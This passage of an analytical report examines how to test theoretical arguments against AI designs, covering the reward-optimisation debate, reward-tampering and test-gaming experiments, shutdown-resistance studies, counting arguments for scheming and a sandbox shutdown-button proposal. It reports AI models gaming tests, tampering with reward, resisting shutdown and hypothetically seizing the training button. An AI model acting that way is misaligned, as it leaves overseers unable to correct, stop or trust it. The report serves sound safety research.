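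A capable robot might later realise that the button exists and what it does, but Turner thought it would still have a reason not to press it. If it cares about tidying, it can foresee that pressing the button would make it more inclined to press buttons, and that less tidying would get done. The "realistic" office assistant reasons the same way when it refuses to rewrite its goal.

Turner disputed the common reply that developers, by keeping the AIs that earn the most reward, must end up with AIs that want reward. He argued that this selection favours anything that correlates with reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects as strongly for reaching red objects as for wanting reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people's main aim isn't to pass on as many genes as possible.

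Cohen's best reply concerns tasks where the AI can't know in advance what earns reward. Suppose developers give it a series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it has to guess where the points come from, test its guesses and then do whatever earns the most. Cohen described this as deliberately optimising reward, and expected that an AI that had learned to do it in games would consider doing it elsewhere. He accepted that an AI trained only to play chess could do well just by trying to win.

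The example shows that a broadly capable AI must be able to work out what earns reward. It is less clear whether it would also tamper with the reward. Two players might both use their scores to learn a game's rules, though one wants to win by playing and the other wants the highest possible score. They would behave alike until they found a fault that gives unlimited points. Training can favour an AI like the second player only if such faults turn up during training and exploiting them increases reward.

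Training probably does include cases where doing the task properly doesn't earn reward, because the people and automatic tests that judge the work make mistakes. If, for example, the judges get 5 per cent of tasks wrong, an AI that does every task properly earns reward on 95 per cent of them, while an AI that gives the judges whatever they will approve earns it on all of them. Training then favours pleasing the judges, if the AI sometimes tries it. This weakens Turner's argument when it is applied to any system trained with imperfect judges, which includes most systems that do complicated work.

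Turner also argued that people seem to learn partly from reward signals in the brain, but most don't spend their lives trying to maximise them. Cohen objected that people also have inborn instincts, such as attraction to others, which appears before experience could have taught it. That makes people a poor model for an AI trained only by reward. His objection doesn't affect Turner's argument about actions that the AI never tries.

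The two positions lead to different predictions in some situations but not in others.

| Situation | Cohen, Hutter and Osborne | Turner |
|---|---|---|
| An unintended solution earned reward during training | The AI uses it | The AI uses it, because training strengthened it |
| A very capable AI, trained on ordinary tasks, first gets a chance to change its reward | It experiments, then takes control | It usually has no wish for the reward itself |
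| A present-day model gets the same chance | No firm prediction | It usually leaves the reward alone |
| A very capable AI could take over the button that people use to train it | It takes over, to secure reward | It may take over, to protect its existing goals |

The last row comes from a remark by Quintin Pope that Turner included in a footnote. An AI that doesn't care about reward may still want to control the button, so that nobody can use it to change what the AI does care about. Turner's argument is therefore little reassurance to someone deciding whether to reject a design because the AI might seize the button.

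### What trained models have done

Researchers use "reward hacking" for two kinds of behaviour that have different implications for the dispute. In specification gaming, an AI finds an unintended way to score well at its task. For example, a model asked to write a working program may write one that only returns the answers the tests expect. In reward tampering, the AI changes the scoring mechanism or the record of its score.

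Developers often see specification gaming in advanced language models. Turner found Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2025, especially prone to cutting corners. Both sides predict this behavior, since a model might return the expected answers because it wants reward or because training strengthened the habit of making tests pass. How often it cheats therefore doesn't show which explanation is right.

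The evidence on reward tampering is more informative. In an experiment published in 2024, Anthropic researchers tried to lead a Claude model in stages from milder kinds of cheating to changing its own reward function. The model changed the function in well under 1 per cent of about 33,000 trials. Turner took this as support for his view, on the grounds that a model whose main goal was reward should have done so far more often.

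The result is evidence against the idea that training by reward automatically produces a reward optimizer. It is weak evidence against Cohen's argument, which is about much more capable agents that plan over long periods. Even a low rate of tampering can still matter to a company that runs millions of tasks.

A model's written reasoning doesn't settle the question either. A model that writes "to get a higher reward, I should do this" may be seeking reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. It may also be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating the way people write about AI. Researchers would have to separate reward from the other possible aims and see which the model chooses.

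Cheating has also become common enough to affect measurements of ability. In June 2026 METR found that its estimate of the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, depended on how it scored cheating. Suppose that a model attempts ten tasks of the same length, completes four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 70 per cent if cheating counts as success, 40 per cent if it counts as failure, and 57 per cent (four of seven) if the evaluator leaves out the cheating attempts. The time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, so the scoring rule determines whether this model's horizon is longer or shorter than these tasks.

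METR found that a capable model in 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, still exploited the gap between what a task's designers wanted and what their scoring measured. This is a reason to doubt any design whose safety depends on a score the system can influence. It isn't evidence that the model wanted the score, because a model trained to pass tests could behave the same way without wanting it.

Experiments on shutdown are equally hard to interpret. In Schlatter and colleagues' experiment with maths problems, the most capable models usually resisted shutdown. Ring and Orseau's survival argument predicts resistance, because an agent that is switched off collects no more reward. Turner's account could also explain the resistance, since training had presumably strengthened the models' habit of finishing tasks and getting round obstacles.

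A common reply is that the instructions were ambiguous. A model could treat finishing the problems as its task and the shutdown as an obstacle. On that reading, it resisted because it was trying to follow instructions and put the wrong one first.

Researchers can test whether ambiguity explains the resistance by telling the models plainly that the shutdown takes priority over the problems. If the resistance disappears, ambiguity is the best explanation. If it continues, the models either ignore clear instructions or have some stronger reason to carry on. Neither outcome would show that they pursue reward. Resistance caused by ambiguity is still a failure for a company that needs an assistant to stop when asked, because real instructions are often ambiguous. But clearer instructions might fix it, so it would be a poor reason to reject the whole design.

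To separate the two positions, a test has to make the model choose between reward and the task. Turner later set out what would prove him wrong. Researchers would have to show that a model trained by reward prefers a higher reward signal to a completed task more than 70 per cent of the time, across varied tasks. They must not have told the model to maximise reward or trained it on examples of doing so. The model would also have to act on the signal itself, for example by changing stored scores or deceiving whoever assigns them.

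Turner predicted that ordinary training wouldn't produce such a model spontaneously, but he now thinks it more likely than he did in 2022. He had been thinking of robots that start training with no concept of reward. A language model has been trained on text about reward before this stage, so it may have thoughts about reward that further training can strengthen. That text includes many stories in which clever AIs pursue reward, and the model may imitate those AIs. To rule out imitation, researchers could repeat the test on a model trained without any text about AI.

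### Whether idealised agents describe real ones

The dispute over reward is one case of a more general doubt. In his 2017 assessment of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's work, Daniel Dewey wrote that he had found no case in which a complete axiomatic description of an AI system had helped anyone predict, explain or fix that system's problems. By this he meant a set of basic principles that fully captures how an agent reasons or decides. His main example was AIXI, which came close to the kind of theory the institute wanted but didn't seem to have been useful for real AI systems.

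Dewey gave several reasons to expect this to continue. Engineers would have to approximate an agent like AIXI, and the approximation might lose the properties that made the theory attractive. The theory's concepts might also be the wrong ones. A neural network that predicts its next input may count as an approximation to an ideal predictor, but describing it that way might not help anyone understand how it works or when it fails. Dewey thought the institute's research had about a 20 per cent chance of significantly helping people build safe advanced AI if little other safety research took place, and about a 10 per cent chance otherwise.

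He also gave some weight to the other side. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration. He thought the institute's staff were thoughtful and counted their confidence as evidence. He acknowledged that the lack of successful applications might only mean that too few people had tried.

Soares replied that AIXI had little influence partly because it combined ideas the field already used. He considered Shannon, Turing and Bayes better examples of useful basic theory. Another commenter drew a comparison with programs that run several processes at once, which can easily corrupt shared data or wait for one another forever. Programmers use a branch of logic to state requirements such as "a process that asks for a resource will eventually get it". This logic describes only part of the program, but it helps them design and check the part where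 such errors occur.

An analyst seldom needs a complete description of a system to reject its design. The case against the office assistant, for example, depends only on the assistant's goal, its planning and its understanding of the button. Dewey's criticism is much weaker against an argument that relies on a few properties people can check than against one that needs the assistant to resemble AIXI in general.

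Defenders of idealised agents can also reply that more capable systems will resemble the ideal more closely, because further training removes the shortcomings that lose reward. Cohen expects more advanced agents to fail less often at finding good policies. Turner accepts that AIXI would kill people and then give itself reward for ever, but he knows of no reason to think that real systems trained by reward gradually turn into AIXI.

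Rising performance can't show whether an AI resembles the agent in the theory. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI earns 99 per cent of the reward an ideal agent would earn in training. It might be a reward optimizer that makes a few mistakes, or a system that cares only about its tasks and misses the last 1 per cent because it never tampers with the reward. Both get the same score, but they would behave very differently if somebody gave them control of the reward.

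Researchers could get better evidence by giving the choice in Turner's test to a series of increasingly capable models trained in the same way. If successive models chose reward 2, 8, 25 and 60 per cent of the time, and weren't imitating stories about AI, the idealised reinforcement learner would be becoming a better guide to their behaviour. If the share stayed near 2 per cent while the models became much better at long tasks, Turner's account would look stronger, though a still more capable model might behave differently. The evidence would be more convincing if theorists had published their predictions first, since both sides can explain most results afterwards.

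## Ways to test a rejection

A company that receives a theoretical argument against a design can test the argument in at least six ways without building the design. Each test checks only some of the five links between the design and the decision (the formal model, the formal property, the side-conditions, the derivation and transfer), so an argument can pass one test and still be wrong.

### Checking the proof

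The most familiar test is to have other people check whether each step of the proof follows from the ones before. A proof assistant such as Lean or Isabelle checks this mechanically, once somebody has translated the definitions, theorem and proof into its formal language.

Theorists have begun to use proof assistants for AI safety. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) studies a scheme in which two AI systems argue for competing answers before a judge with far less computing power. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, a Lean project from DeepMind, confirms that the paper's main protocol is correct and reports no error in the original. The formal theorem differs from the paper's in that it leaves out memory use, measures time only by the debaters' and judge's queries to an outside source, and changes one definition in a way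 that makes the result slightly stronger. *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* (Irving, 2023) calls it "a fairly simple theorem".

Theorems about shutdown would take more groundwork. The pseudonymous commenter lunatic at large writes in *lunatic at large's shortform* that Lean's main library of mathematics contains almost no game theory. Anyone formalising the off-switch game would therefore have to write many of the definitions from scratch, and could get any of them wrong.

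The clearest examples of errors that this test can catch come from other fields. *Lean Atlas* (2026) reports that Tooby-Smith found an error in a widely cited physics paper by formalising it in Lean. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. About 42 per cent of the main results came with Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), and OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error in one of them. OpenAI also revised 14 others. A proof assistant would reject a step that depended on a wrong sign, which a person reading hundreds of manuscripts could easily miss.

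*Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026) notes that language models have found bugs in Lean and other proof assistants that let them get defective proofs accepted. It says a formalised proof is still much more likely to be right than a long, unfamiliar informal one.

A more common problem is that the software checks something other than what people wrote. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give an example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They wrote a faulty proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorises the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 this product equals −1 and the polynomial equals 1. When they asked ChatGPT to put the argument into Lean, it produced a valid proof using the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it even though the written argument was wrong.

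Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's announced solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. One estimate in OpenAI's paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five and so proves less. They don't claim the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

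A mismatch like this matters to designers who want to repair a rejected design, because they use the written argument to identify which feature causes the failure. If the checked proof uses different reasoning, the written explanation may be wrong even if the theorem is true, and the designers could remove the wrong feature.

The formal statement can also be wrong. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes a Lean library for machine learning theory that was written with the help of AI agents. Three false statements survived several rounds of checking by the AI. The agents kept leaving gaps in the proofs and proposing ever larger rewrites until a person constructed counterexamples. *AI4SLT* recommends looking for counterexamples before attempting a proof, and rechecking the statement when nobody can fill a gap.

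A theorem can be true simply because nothing meets its conditions. Suppose an analyst proves in Lean that every design meeting five conditions resists shutdown. If the conditions contradict one another, no design can meet them all, but Lean will still accept the proof. It would also accept a proof that every such design allows shutdown. The analyst can rule this out by constructing one simple design that meets all five conditions.

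A proof of safety can also depend mostly on its definitions. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) formalises the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which shows that an agent whose preferences obey certain axioms acts as though it maximises expected utility. The paper's Lean definition of an aligned AI system includes respecting clear human preferences and avoiding catastrophic outcomes. Lean can check what follows from that definition, but somebody still has to show that a real system fits it.

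People therefore have to read the definitions and the final statement even if they leave the proof to the software. *Lean Atlas* describes a tool that makes this easier by picking out the definitions that determine what a chosen theorem means.

### Looking for hidden premises

A valid proof can depend on a premise that few readers notice. A reader can find such premises by identifying what each step assumes, then checking whether those assumptions are true of the systems in question. This mainly tests the side-conditions, but it can also expose a poor choice of formal model.

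In 2024 Iris van Rooij and co-authors published a proof that producing human-like AI by learning from data is intractable, meaning the computation needed grows impractically fast with the size of the problem. Their formal model represents human behaviour as pairs of a situation and a response, and the task is to produce a program that responds as people might. The proof concerns what AI can do rather than whether it is safe, but it has the same structure as a rejection.

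Guerzhoy (2024) replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about how those pairs are distributed. An illustrative example shows why the distribution matters. A learner has to predict a yes or no from 30 yes-or-no features. If every possible rule is allowed, the learner can infer nothing about new cases from those it has seen, so it needs to see all 2^30, or about a billion. But if the answer always equals one of the features or its opposite, there are only 60 possible rules, and six well-chosen examples are enough to find the right one. A proof that the first task is hard therefore does not imply that the second is hard. To apply such a proof to human behaviour, one would have to show that human behaviour is as hard to learn as the cases in the proof.

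Guerzhoy described two barriers to repairing the argument. Somebody would have to define "human-like" precisely and account for the fact that each learning system favours some rules over others. These barriers mean that this proof hasn't ruled out learning human-like behaviour in practice, but such learning could still be impractical.

In a later workshop paper, Guerzhoy (2026) divided sceptical arguments about AI into claims that no algorithm can do a task, claims that any algorithm would take too long, and claims that learning the task would need too much data. The division helps a reader know what to check. The first kind often rests on the assumption that the system must be right in every case. The second often concerns only the hardest cases, and the third depends on the assumptions built into the learner before it sees any data.

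Some premises are conjectures that most experts believe but nobody has proved. One is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which limits how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. OpenAI announced a disproof on 26 October 2026, according to Hindustan Times, and released it for experts to examine. If the disproof is right, every result that assumes the hypothesis no longer establishes its conclusion, even if its derivation contains no mistake.

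Proof assistants can help with this test because they record which premises a proof uses. *Proofs Without Nominals* (2026), a study of Gödel's formal argument for the existence of God, checks every theorem in both Isabelle and Lean and tabulates the postulates each proof needs. A reader who rejects one postulate can use such a table to see which conclusions are at risk. But a premise hidden in a definition, such as "the data may follow any distribution", may be missing from the table, because the software doesn't treat it as a postulate.

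### Trying to prove the opposite

Nancy Lynch, a computer scientist known for impossibility results about networks of computers, advised researchers to try to prove that a task is impossible until they get stuck, then try to find a method that does it, and keep alternating. A researcher who works only on the impossibility proof may spend years on a task that turns out to be possible.

One way to test a rejection is to try to design a system that has the safety property, as the builders did in the latent-knowledge contest. If a design has the property and meets every condition of the theorem, the derivation must contain a mistake. If it has the property but breaks one of the conditions, the theorem stands, and the debate can focus on that condition.

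Research on debate builds on theorems about interactive proofs, which establish that a very powerful computer can convince a much weaker one of the answers to a huge range of questions. Such a method would suit people who need to supervise an AI more capable than they are, but the theorems are false when the computation can consult a black box, meaning a source of answers whose workings nobody can inspect, such as a person's judgement. An analyst who stopped at that result might have been too quick to reject every scheme in which people check a more capable AI by questioning it.

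Brown-Cohen and colleagues looked for a scheme that would work despite the negative theorems. They proved that, under certain assumptions, checking can be efficient again if two AI systems compete to convince the judge. *How to Avoid Debate*, a 2026 follow-up, objects that debate requires two equally able systems, one of them truthful, which may not be realistic. It returns to a single AI and presents proof systems for computations that consult human judgement or the web. These systems can't do everything that classic proof systems do when no black box is involved, because the negative theorems are still correct, but those theorems turned out to be a poor reason to give up on the whole approach.

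After proving limits on how efficiently anyone can align an AI with all human values, Nayebi also looked for a smaller target that those limits allow, and chose corrigibility. Someone who read only the negative results might have concluded that provable alignment was hopeless.

Failing to prove the opposite of a rejection is much weaker evidence than succeeding. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, consider an AI that suggests possible answers to a problem and a checker that tests each one. If the checker accepts an answer, the matter is settled. But they prove that if the general question is undecidable, a system that gives up after a limited number of attempts and reports that no answer exists will be wrong about infinitely many problems, however good its suggestions are. So a team that asks a powerful AI for a safe design and gets nothing usable has learned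 something about how hard the search is, but it hasn't proved that no safe design exists.

Both sides can also make the same mistake. If two teams use a formal model in which an agent can't influence the people who press its button, one team may prove that a design is safe and the other that a rival design is unsafe. Neither would notice that a real agent could talk people out of pressing it.

### Weakening one assumption at a time

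An analyst can also remove or weaken each assumption in turn and see whether the conclusion still holds. This gives an idea of how far a real system could differ from the formal model before the result stops applying.

The office assistant from the beginning of this report gains 2.4 points of expected value by locking the door. That calculation assumes that the assistant loses nothing by locking it. If it loses 1 point, perhaps because it has to interrupt its work, it still locks the door. It leaves the door unlocked only if the loss is above 2.4 points, and in that case the calculation no longer supports rejecting the design.

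Assumptions should also be tested together, because two changes can overturn a rejection when neither does alone. The calculation also assumes that someone will press the button with probability 0.5 if the assistant doesn't interfere. If this probability is only 0.2, and locking the door still reduces it to 0.1, the assistant gains 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 points by locking the door, so it still does so if there is no penalty. If locking also carries a penalty of 1 point, which isn't enough to change the result by itself, the assistant would end up 0.4 points worse off, so it doesn't interfere.

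Ten assumptions form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. An analyst usually can't test them all, but can start with assumptions that the same fact would make false. For example, a small office might be unlikely to have either a press or a locked door.

This test can strengthen a positive result too. In the original 2018 model of debate, the honest debater might have to simulate an AI for an exponential number of steps, which no real system could do for a large problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed new protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. Their protocols also cover AI systems that behave randomly, whereas the original model covered only deterministic ones.

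*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) proposes giving an AI the goal of being shut down and putting the shutdown button just outside a sandbox, a restricted environment that the AI would have to escape to reach the button. An AI that becomes able to escape will press the button, which warns its developers before anyone builds a more dangerous model. The paper presents this argument as an informal theorem with four assumptions and explains what each one contributes.

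| Assumption | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Any AI with dangerous abilities could also escape the sandbox | An AI becomes dangerous in a way the developers didn't anticipate, without being able to reach the button |
| Abilities don't make large sudden jumps | One model can't escape, and the next is already dangerous |
| An AI that can escape does so immediately and presses the button | The AI escapes later, or for another purpose |
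| People stop building stronger AI after a press | They ignore the warning |

Weakening the second assumption shows how much ability can jump between models before the argument fails. Suppose, for illustration, that ability is a single score, and that an AI can escape at 60 and becomes dangerous at 100. If no new model scores more than 40 points above the last, at least one model will be able to escape before any model is dangerous. A jump from 55 to 105 would defeat the argument. Developers could compare this margin with the improvements between their recent models, though real abilities don't fit on one scale.

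The same method shows how narrow some impossibility results are. For example, Pérez-Acle's simulations replaced hostile programs with random ones. Kang and Kim note that their result about searches that give up no longer applies if someone knows a computable limit on how far the search must go. For problems with such a known limit, the system's "no" is reliable.

If a proof fails when an analyst removes an assumption, the conclusion may still be true, and another proof may reach it without that assumption. A counterexample, in which the remaining premises are true and the conclusion is false, shows that those premises aren't enough. *Proofs Without Nominals* uses Nitpick, a program that works with Isabelle and searches for small counterexamples. If Nitpick finds none, a larger one may still exist.

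### Trying the argument on a familiar system

Some arguments are general enough to apply to systems whose behaviour is already known. If such an argument predicts that an existing system will fail and the system doesn't, at least one of the five links is broken. Only this test, of the six, compares the whole argument with how real systems behave, so it is especially useful for checking transfer.

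Critics have used it against counting arguments for scheming. A scheming AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. According to the simplest counting argument, almost any long-term goal would give an AI a reason to scheme, while relatively few goals would make it behave well for its own sake. If training is equally likely to produce any of these goals, it will probably produce a schemer.

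In 2024 Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalise to examples they haven't seen. Suppose a network learns a yes-or-no rule from 924 of the 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no features. There are 2^100 rules that fit all 924 examples and differ on the other 100. On average they get half of those 100 right, and fewer than one in 10^22 get at least 95 right. If each rule were equally likely, we would expect the network to do no better than a coin toss on new examples. In practice networks often do far better, so training doesn't pick at random from the rules that fit.

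Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted the settings of a network's parameters, or the programs, that produce a behaviour, rather than the behaviours themselves. Simple rules usually correspond to many more settings than complicated rules do, so this count correctly predicts that networks generalise. It might also favour scheming, since a schemer's goal can be simple.

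That reply preserves counting as a method, but it makes the conclusion about scheming much harder to support. Anyone arguing for it must now show that the goals that lead to scheming account for more of the parameter settings that fit the training than other goals do, not just that there are many such goals. Nobody has done that count for a large network. Even that count would leave out the effect of the training process, as Yao's argument about safe settings does.

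Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report on scheming contains a looser version of the argument, in which there are so many ways to scheme that scheming has a substantial probability unless there is good reason to think training avoids them all. This version fits the evidence about generalisation better. Before anyone had trained a neural network, it would have been reasonable to think there was a substantial chance it would fail on new examples, and to lower that estimate when networks succeeded. But because the probability of scheming should also change with evidence, the looser argument supports concern and further testing more than it supports rejecting a design.

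The philosopher Marcus Arvan makes an even more general argument in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. He compares an AI that has learned to tell people the truth with one that has learned to tell the truth until a particular date, when it gains power over humanity, and to lie after that. The two behave identically until then, so no earlier behavioural test can distinguish them. Since researchers can test only a tiny part of the endless situations an AI might face, Arvan concludes that they can never reliably establish that an AI is aligned.

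Applying the argument to familiar things shows that it isn't a reason to reject AI in particular. The record of any bridge still standing fits both "it will carry traffic" and "it will carry traffic until next Tuesday". Similarly, a colleague who has been honest for twenty years might be waiting for a better opportunity to cheat. Arvan accepts the comparison with people. He thinks we can get adequate behaviour from AI only the way we get it from people, through police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad.

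The objection that Arvan's argument also applies to people therefore doesn't refute it, but it does change the practical conclusion. If society can live with people whose good intentions nobody can prove, lack of proof isn't enough to reject an AI. The case for rejection then depends on whether AI differs from people in ways that make the usual safeguards fail. Arvan mentions evidence of such differences, for example that language models can recognise tests and conceal their abilities, but that evidence comes from experiments and his proof doesn't depend on it.

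The argument is right about one limit of testing. Suppose we start with a 49 per cent chance that an AI is honest, a 1 per cent chance that it will be honest only until it gains power, and a 50 per cent chance that it lies whenever lying helps. Tests then rule out the third possibility. The chance that it is honest rises to 98 per cent, and the chance that it is honest only until it gains power doubles to 2 per cent. More tests of the same kind won't change the 49 to 1 ratio between them.

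Evidence about how the system works can change that ratio. Two programs that have behaved identically so far can have different code, and one that starts lying on a set date must contain something that responds to the date. Anyone can look for this in a short payroll program, but researchers can't yet do it reliably for a large neural network. Arvan thinks they never will, but his example of two rules with the same past behaviour doesn't show that.

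A serious limitation of this fifth test is that it can't refute an argument about very capable AI that makes no prediction about bridges, people or present-day models. Cohen's argument that sufficiently advanced agents will seize control of their reward is an example. The lack of a familiar counterexample is not evidence for such an argument, so the analyst has to rely on the other tests.

### Asking outsiders for counterexamples

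People who have worked on an argument for months can stop noticing what it takes for granted. Outsiders can look for cases where its central theory is false. An external review published in April 2026 shows how this works, although it examined an argument that a model was safe to use, not one for rejecting it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. (A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.)

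Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the safety case for three months. They first read it separately and wrote down their concerns, so that nobody would simply adopt a colleague's opinion. They then checked its scope and logic, built their own model of the system, and worked out how the system could cause severe harm. After that they looked for counterexamples and developed three "counter-cases", which are structured arguments that the safety case is inadequate.

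One theory the reviewers challenged was that a misaligned AI can cause severe harm only if it understands its own situation and can hide its actions as well as the most skilled people. The theory relies on the premise that human employees under ordinary supervision can't cause severe harm. The reviewers searched history for people who had caused such harm without hiding anything, and found two main examples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused losses estimated at $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

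The CrowdStrike example is stronger than the Knight Capital one. DeepMind hadn't defined severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own thresholds, one of which was a loss of more than $1 billion. Knight Capital lost less than half that. Both events were accidents, and DeepMind could reply that an AI causing such a fault on purpose would need some skill at hiding to make it look innocent. Still, the CrowdStrike failure shows that one bad change can get past ordinary controls and do enormous damage, so DeepMind would need a better reason to think that only an exceptionally stealthy AI could cause severe harm.

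Searching for counterexamples in this way checks the formal model, or the theory that takes its place in an informal argument. It also checks transfer, because the examples come from real organisations. The reviewers could find the CrowdStrike case without access to Gemini, because all they needed was a clear statement of the theory and enough knowledge of other industries to think of an exception.

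To test a rejection, outside reviewers would have to look for a system that fits the description of the rejected design but still has the safety property. Barrett and colleagues did the opposite. They set out to show that the system wasn't safe, to counter the developer's natural bias towards thinking it was. A team that has rejected a design may be biased the other way. If its theory is that any agent that plans ahead will protect its off switch, for example, MuZero is enough to refute it. The team could then restrict the theory to agents that understand the switch, and the reviewers could look for another exception.

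Outsiders often lack information that the developers have. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case didn't know exactly which tools the model would use or which employees would use it. They had little contact with the company beyond a clarification at the start and comments on a draft, so they spent time reconstructing things that DeepMind might have been able to tell them. They noted that with closer contact, they could have asked for the missing information before doing the rest of the review. A counterexample found without that information may be irrelevant to the actual system, so the developers need a chance to reply and the reviewers a chance to answer.

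## How much weight a rejection deserves

Even after testing an argument against a design, a company usually knows only that the proof is probably correct and that its conditions probably hold, and it still has to decide whether to build the design.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, described a way to get from doubts about an argument to a probability. They were interested in disasters that scientists had calculated to be extremely unlikely, such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth. A safety report gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that its own reasoning is sound. If X is the disaster and A is the statement that the argument is sound, then

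P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where P(X | A) is the probability of X if A is true. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. We think there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it does. The second term is then one in a million, so the risk is about a thousand times higher than the report's figure.

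The possibility of an error in the reasoning matters more when the estimate is more extreme. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes the same point for courts, and reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^−40 that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. If there were even a one in a million chance that the reasoning was wrong, and a one in a million chance of disaster in that case, the probability of disaster from this source alone would be 10^−12, which is 10^28 times as large as 10^−40.

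Doubt about the argument has the opposite effect on a rejection. X now means that the design lacks the safety property. If the argument is a sound proof, P(X | A) is 1, so doubt can only lower the estimate, and never below P(X | not A). That probability may be high, because a flawed argument against a design doesn't make the design safe.

### How often arguments are wrong

Ord and colleagues say an argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculation. To predict whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer might use Newton's mechanics as the theory. The model specifies which bodies to include and their positions, speeds and masses, and the calculation works out their paths. The theory and model needn't be exactly true, only accurate enough for the purpose.

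Each part has failed in practice. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, using a theory of heat that didn't include radioactivity. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

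The theory behind a rejection might be that capable AI systems maximise expected utility. The model would include the formal property and the side-conditions, and the calculation would be the derivation.

Ord and colleagues also collected evidence on error rates. One analysis estimated that medical journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal were scrutinised as closely as the leading ones. About 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses given in hospitals were wrong, and about 11 per cent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. The more steps an argument has, the more likely it is to contain a mistake. A safety analysis for an American particle collider took about 30 steps to reach a risk below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least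 one mistake would be about 0.3 per cent, far larger than the estimated risk.

That analysis was flawed because it relied partly on the fact that natural collisions hadn't destroyed the Earth. Nobody could have observed a destroyed Earth, however common such disasters were. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected this five years after the collider started running. Their new estimate of the risk was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, so the original conclusion held despite the flaw.

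These rates are a poor guide to how reliable a theorem about AI is. Most of them are for slips in calculation, which a proof assistant can catch. A rejection is most likely to fail in its theory or model, but Ord and colleagues give only historical examples of such failures, not rates. An analyst therefore has to estimate the chance of failure case by case.

### A worked example

Suppose an analyst rejects the office assistant because of a theorem (all the numbers are illustrative). The proof is correct with probability 0.98, its conditions hold for the real assistant with probability 0.7, and the formal property matches the one the company wants with probability 0.8. If these are independent, the argument is sound with probability 0.98 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.55. Suppose also that the assistant would lack the property with probability 0.6 if the argument were unsound. The overall probability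 that the assistant lacks the property is then 0.55 + 0.6 × 0.45, or about 0.82.

The table shows how this would change if the analyst became more confident in one part or found another argument.

| Change | Probability that an argument is sound | Probability that the design lacks the property |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| The proof is certainly correct | 0.56 | 0.824 |
| The formal property matches with probability 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
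| The conditions hold with probability 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| A second, independent argument is equally strong | 0.80 | 0.92 |

A perfect check of the proof would make almost no difference because the proof was already the strongest part. Studying the conditions could matter much more, but if the analyst found that they didn't hold, the probability would fall to 0.6.

The last row is correct only if the two arguments are independent. The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider combined several arguments in this way. Any black holes the collider made should evaporate. If they didn't, they probably couldn't lose their electric charge, so natural collisions would already have shown whether they were dangerous. If they could lose it, dense stars would not have survived as long as they have if such black holes were dangerous. Two theorems about the assistant would help less if they shared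 a doubtful condition. If both needed the condition that has probability 0.7, the total would be 0.87 instead of 0.92.

The example treats the proof, the conditions and the property as independent, but an analyst who is careless about one may be careless about the others. The analyst can avoid this assumption by estimating the probability of each part given that the earlier ones hold. Even without those estimates, the error is limited. The probability that the argument is sound is at least 0.48, because the three chances of failure add up to 0.52, and at most 0.7, the probability that its weakest part holds. The total is therefore between 0.79 and 0.88.

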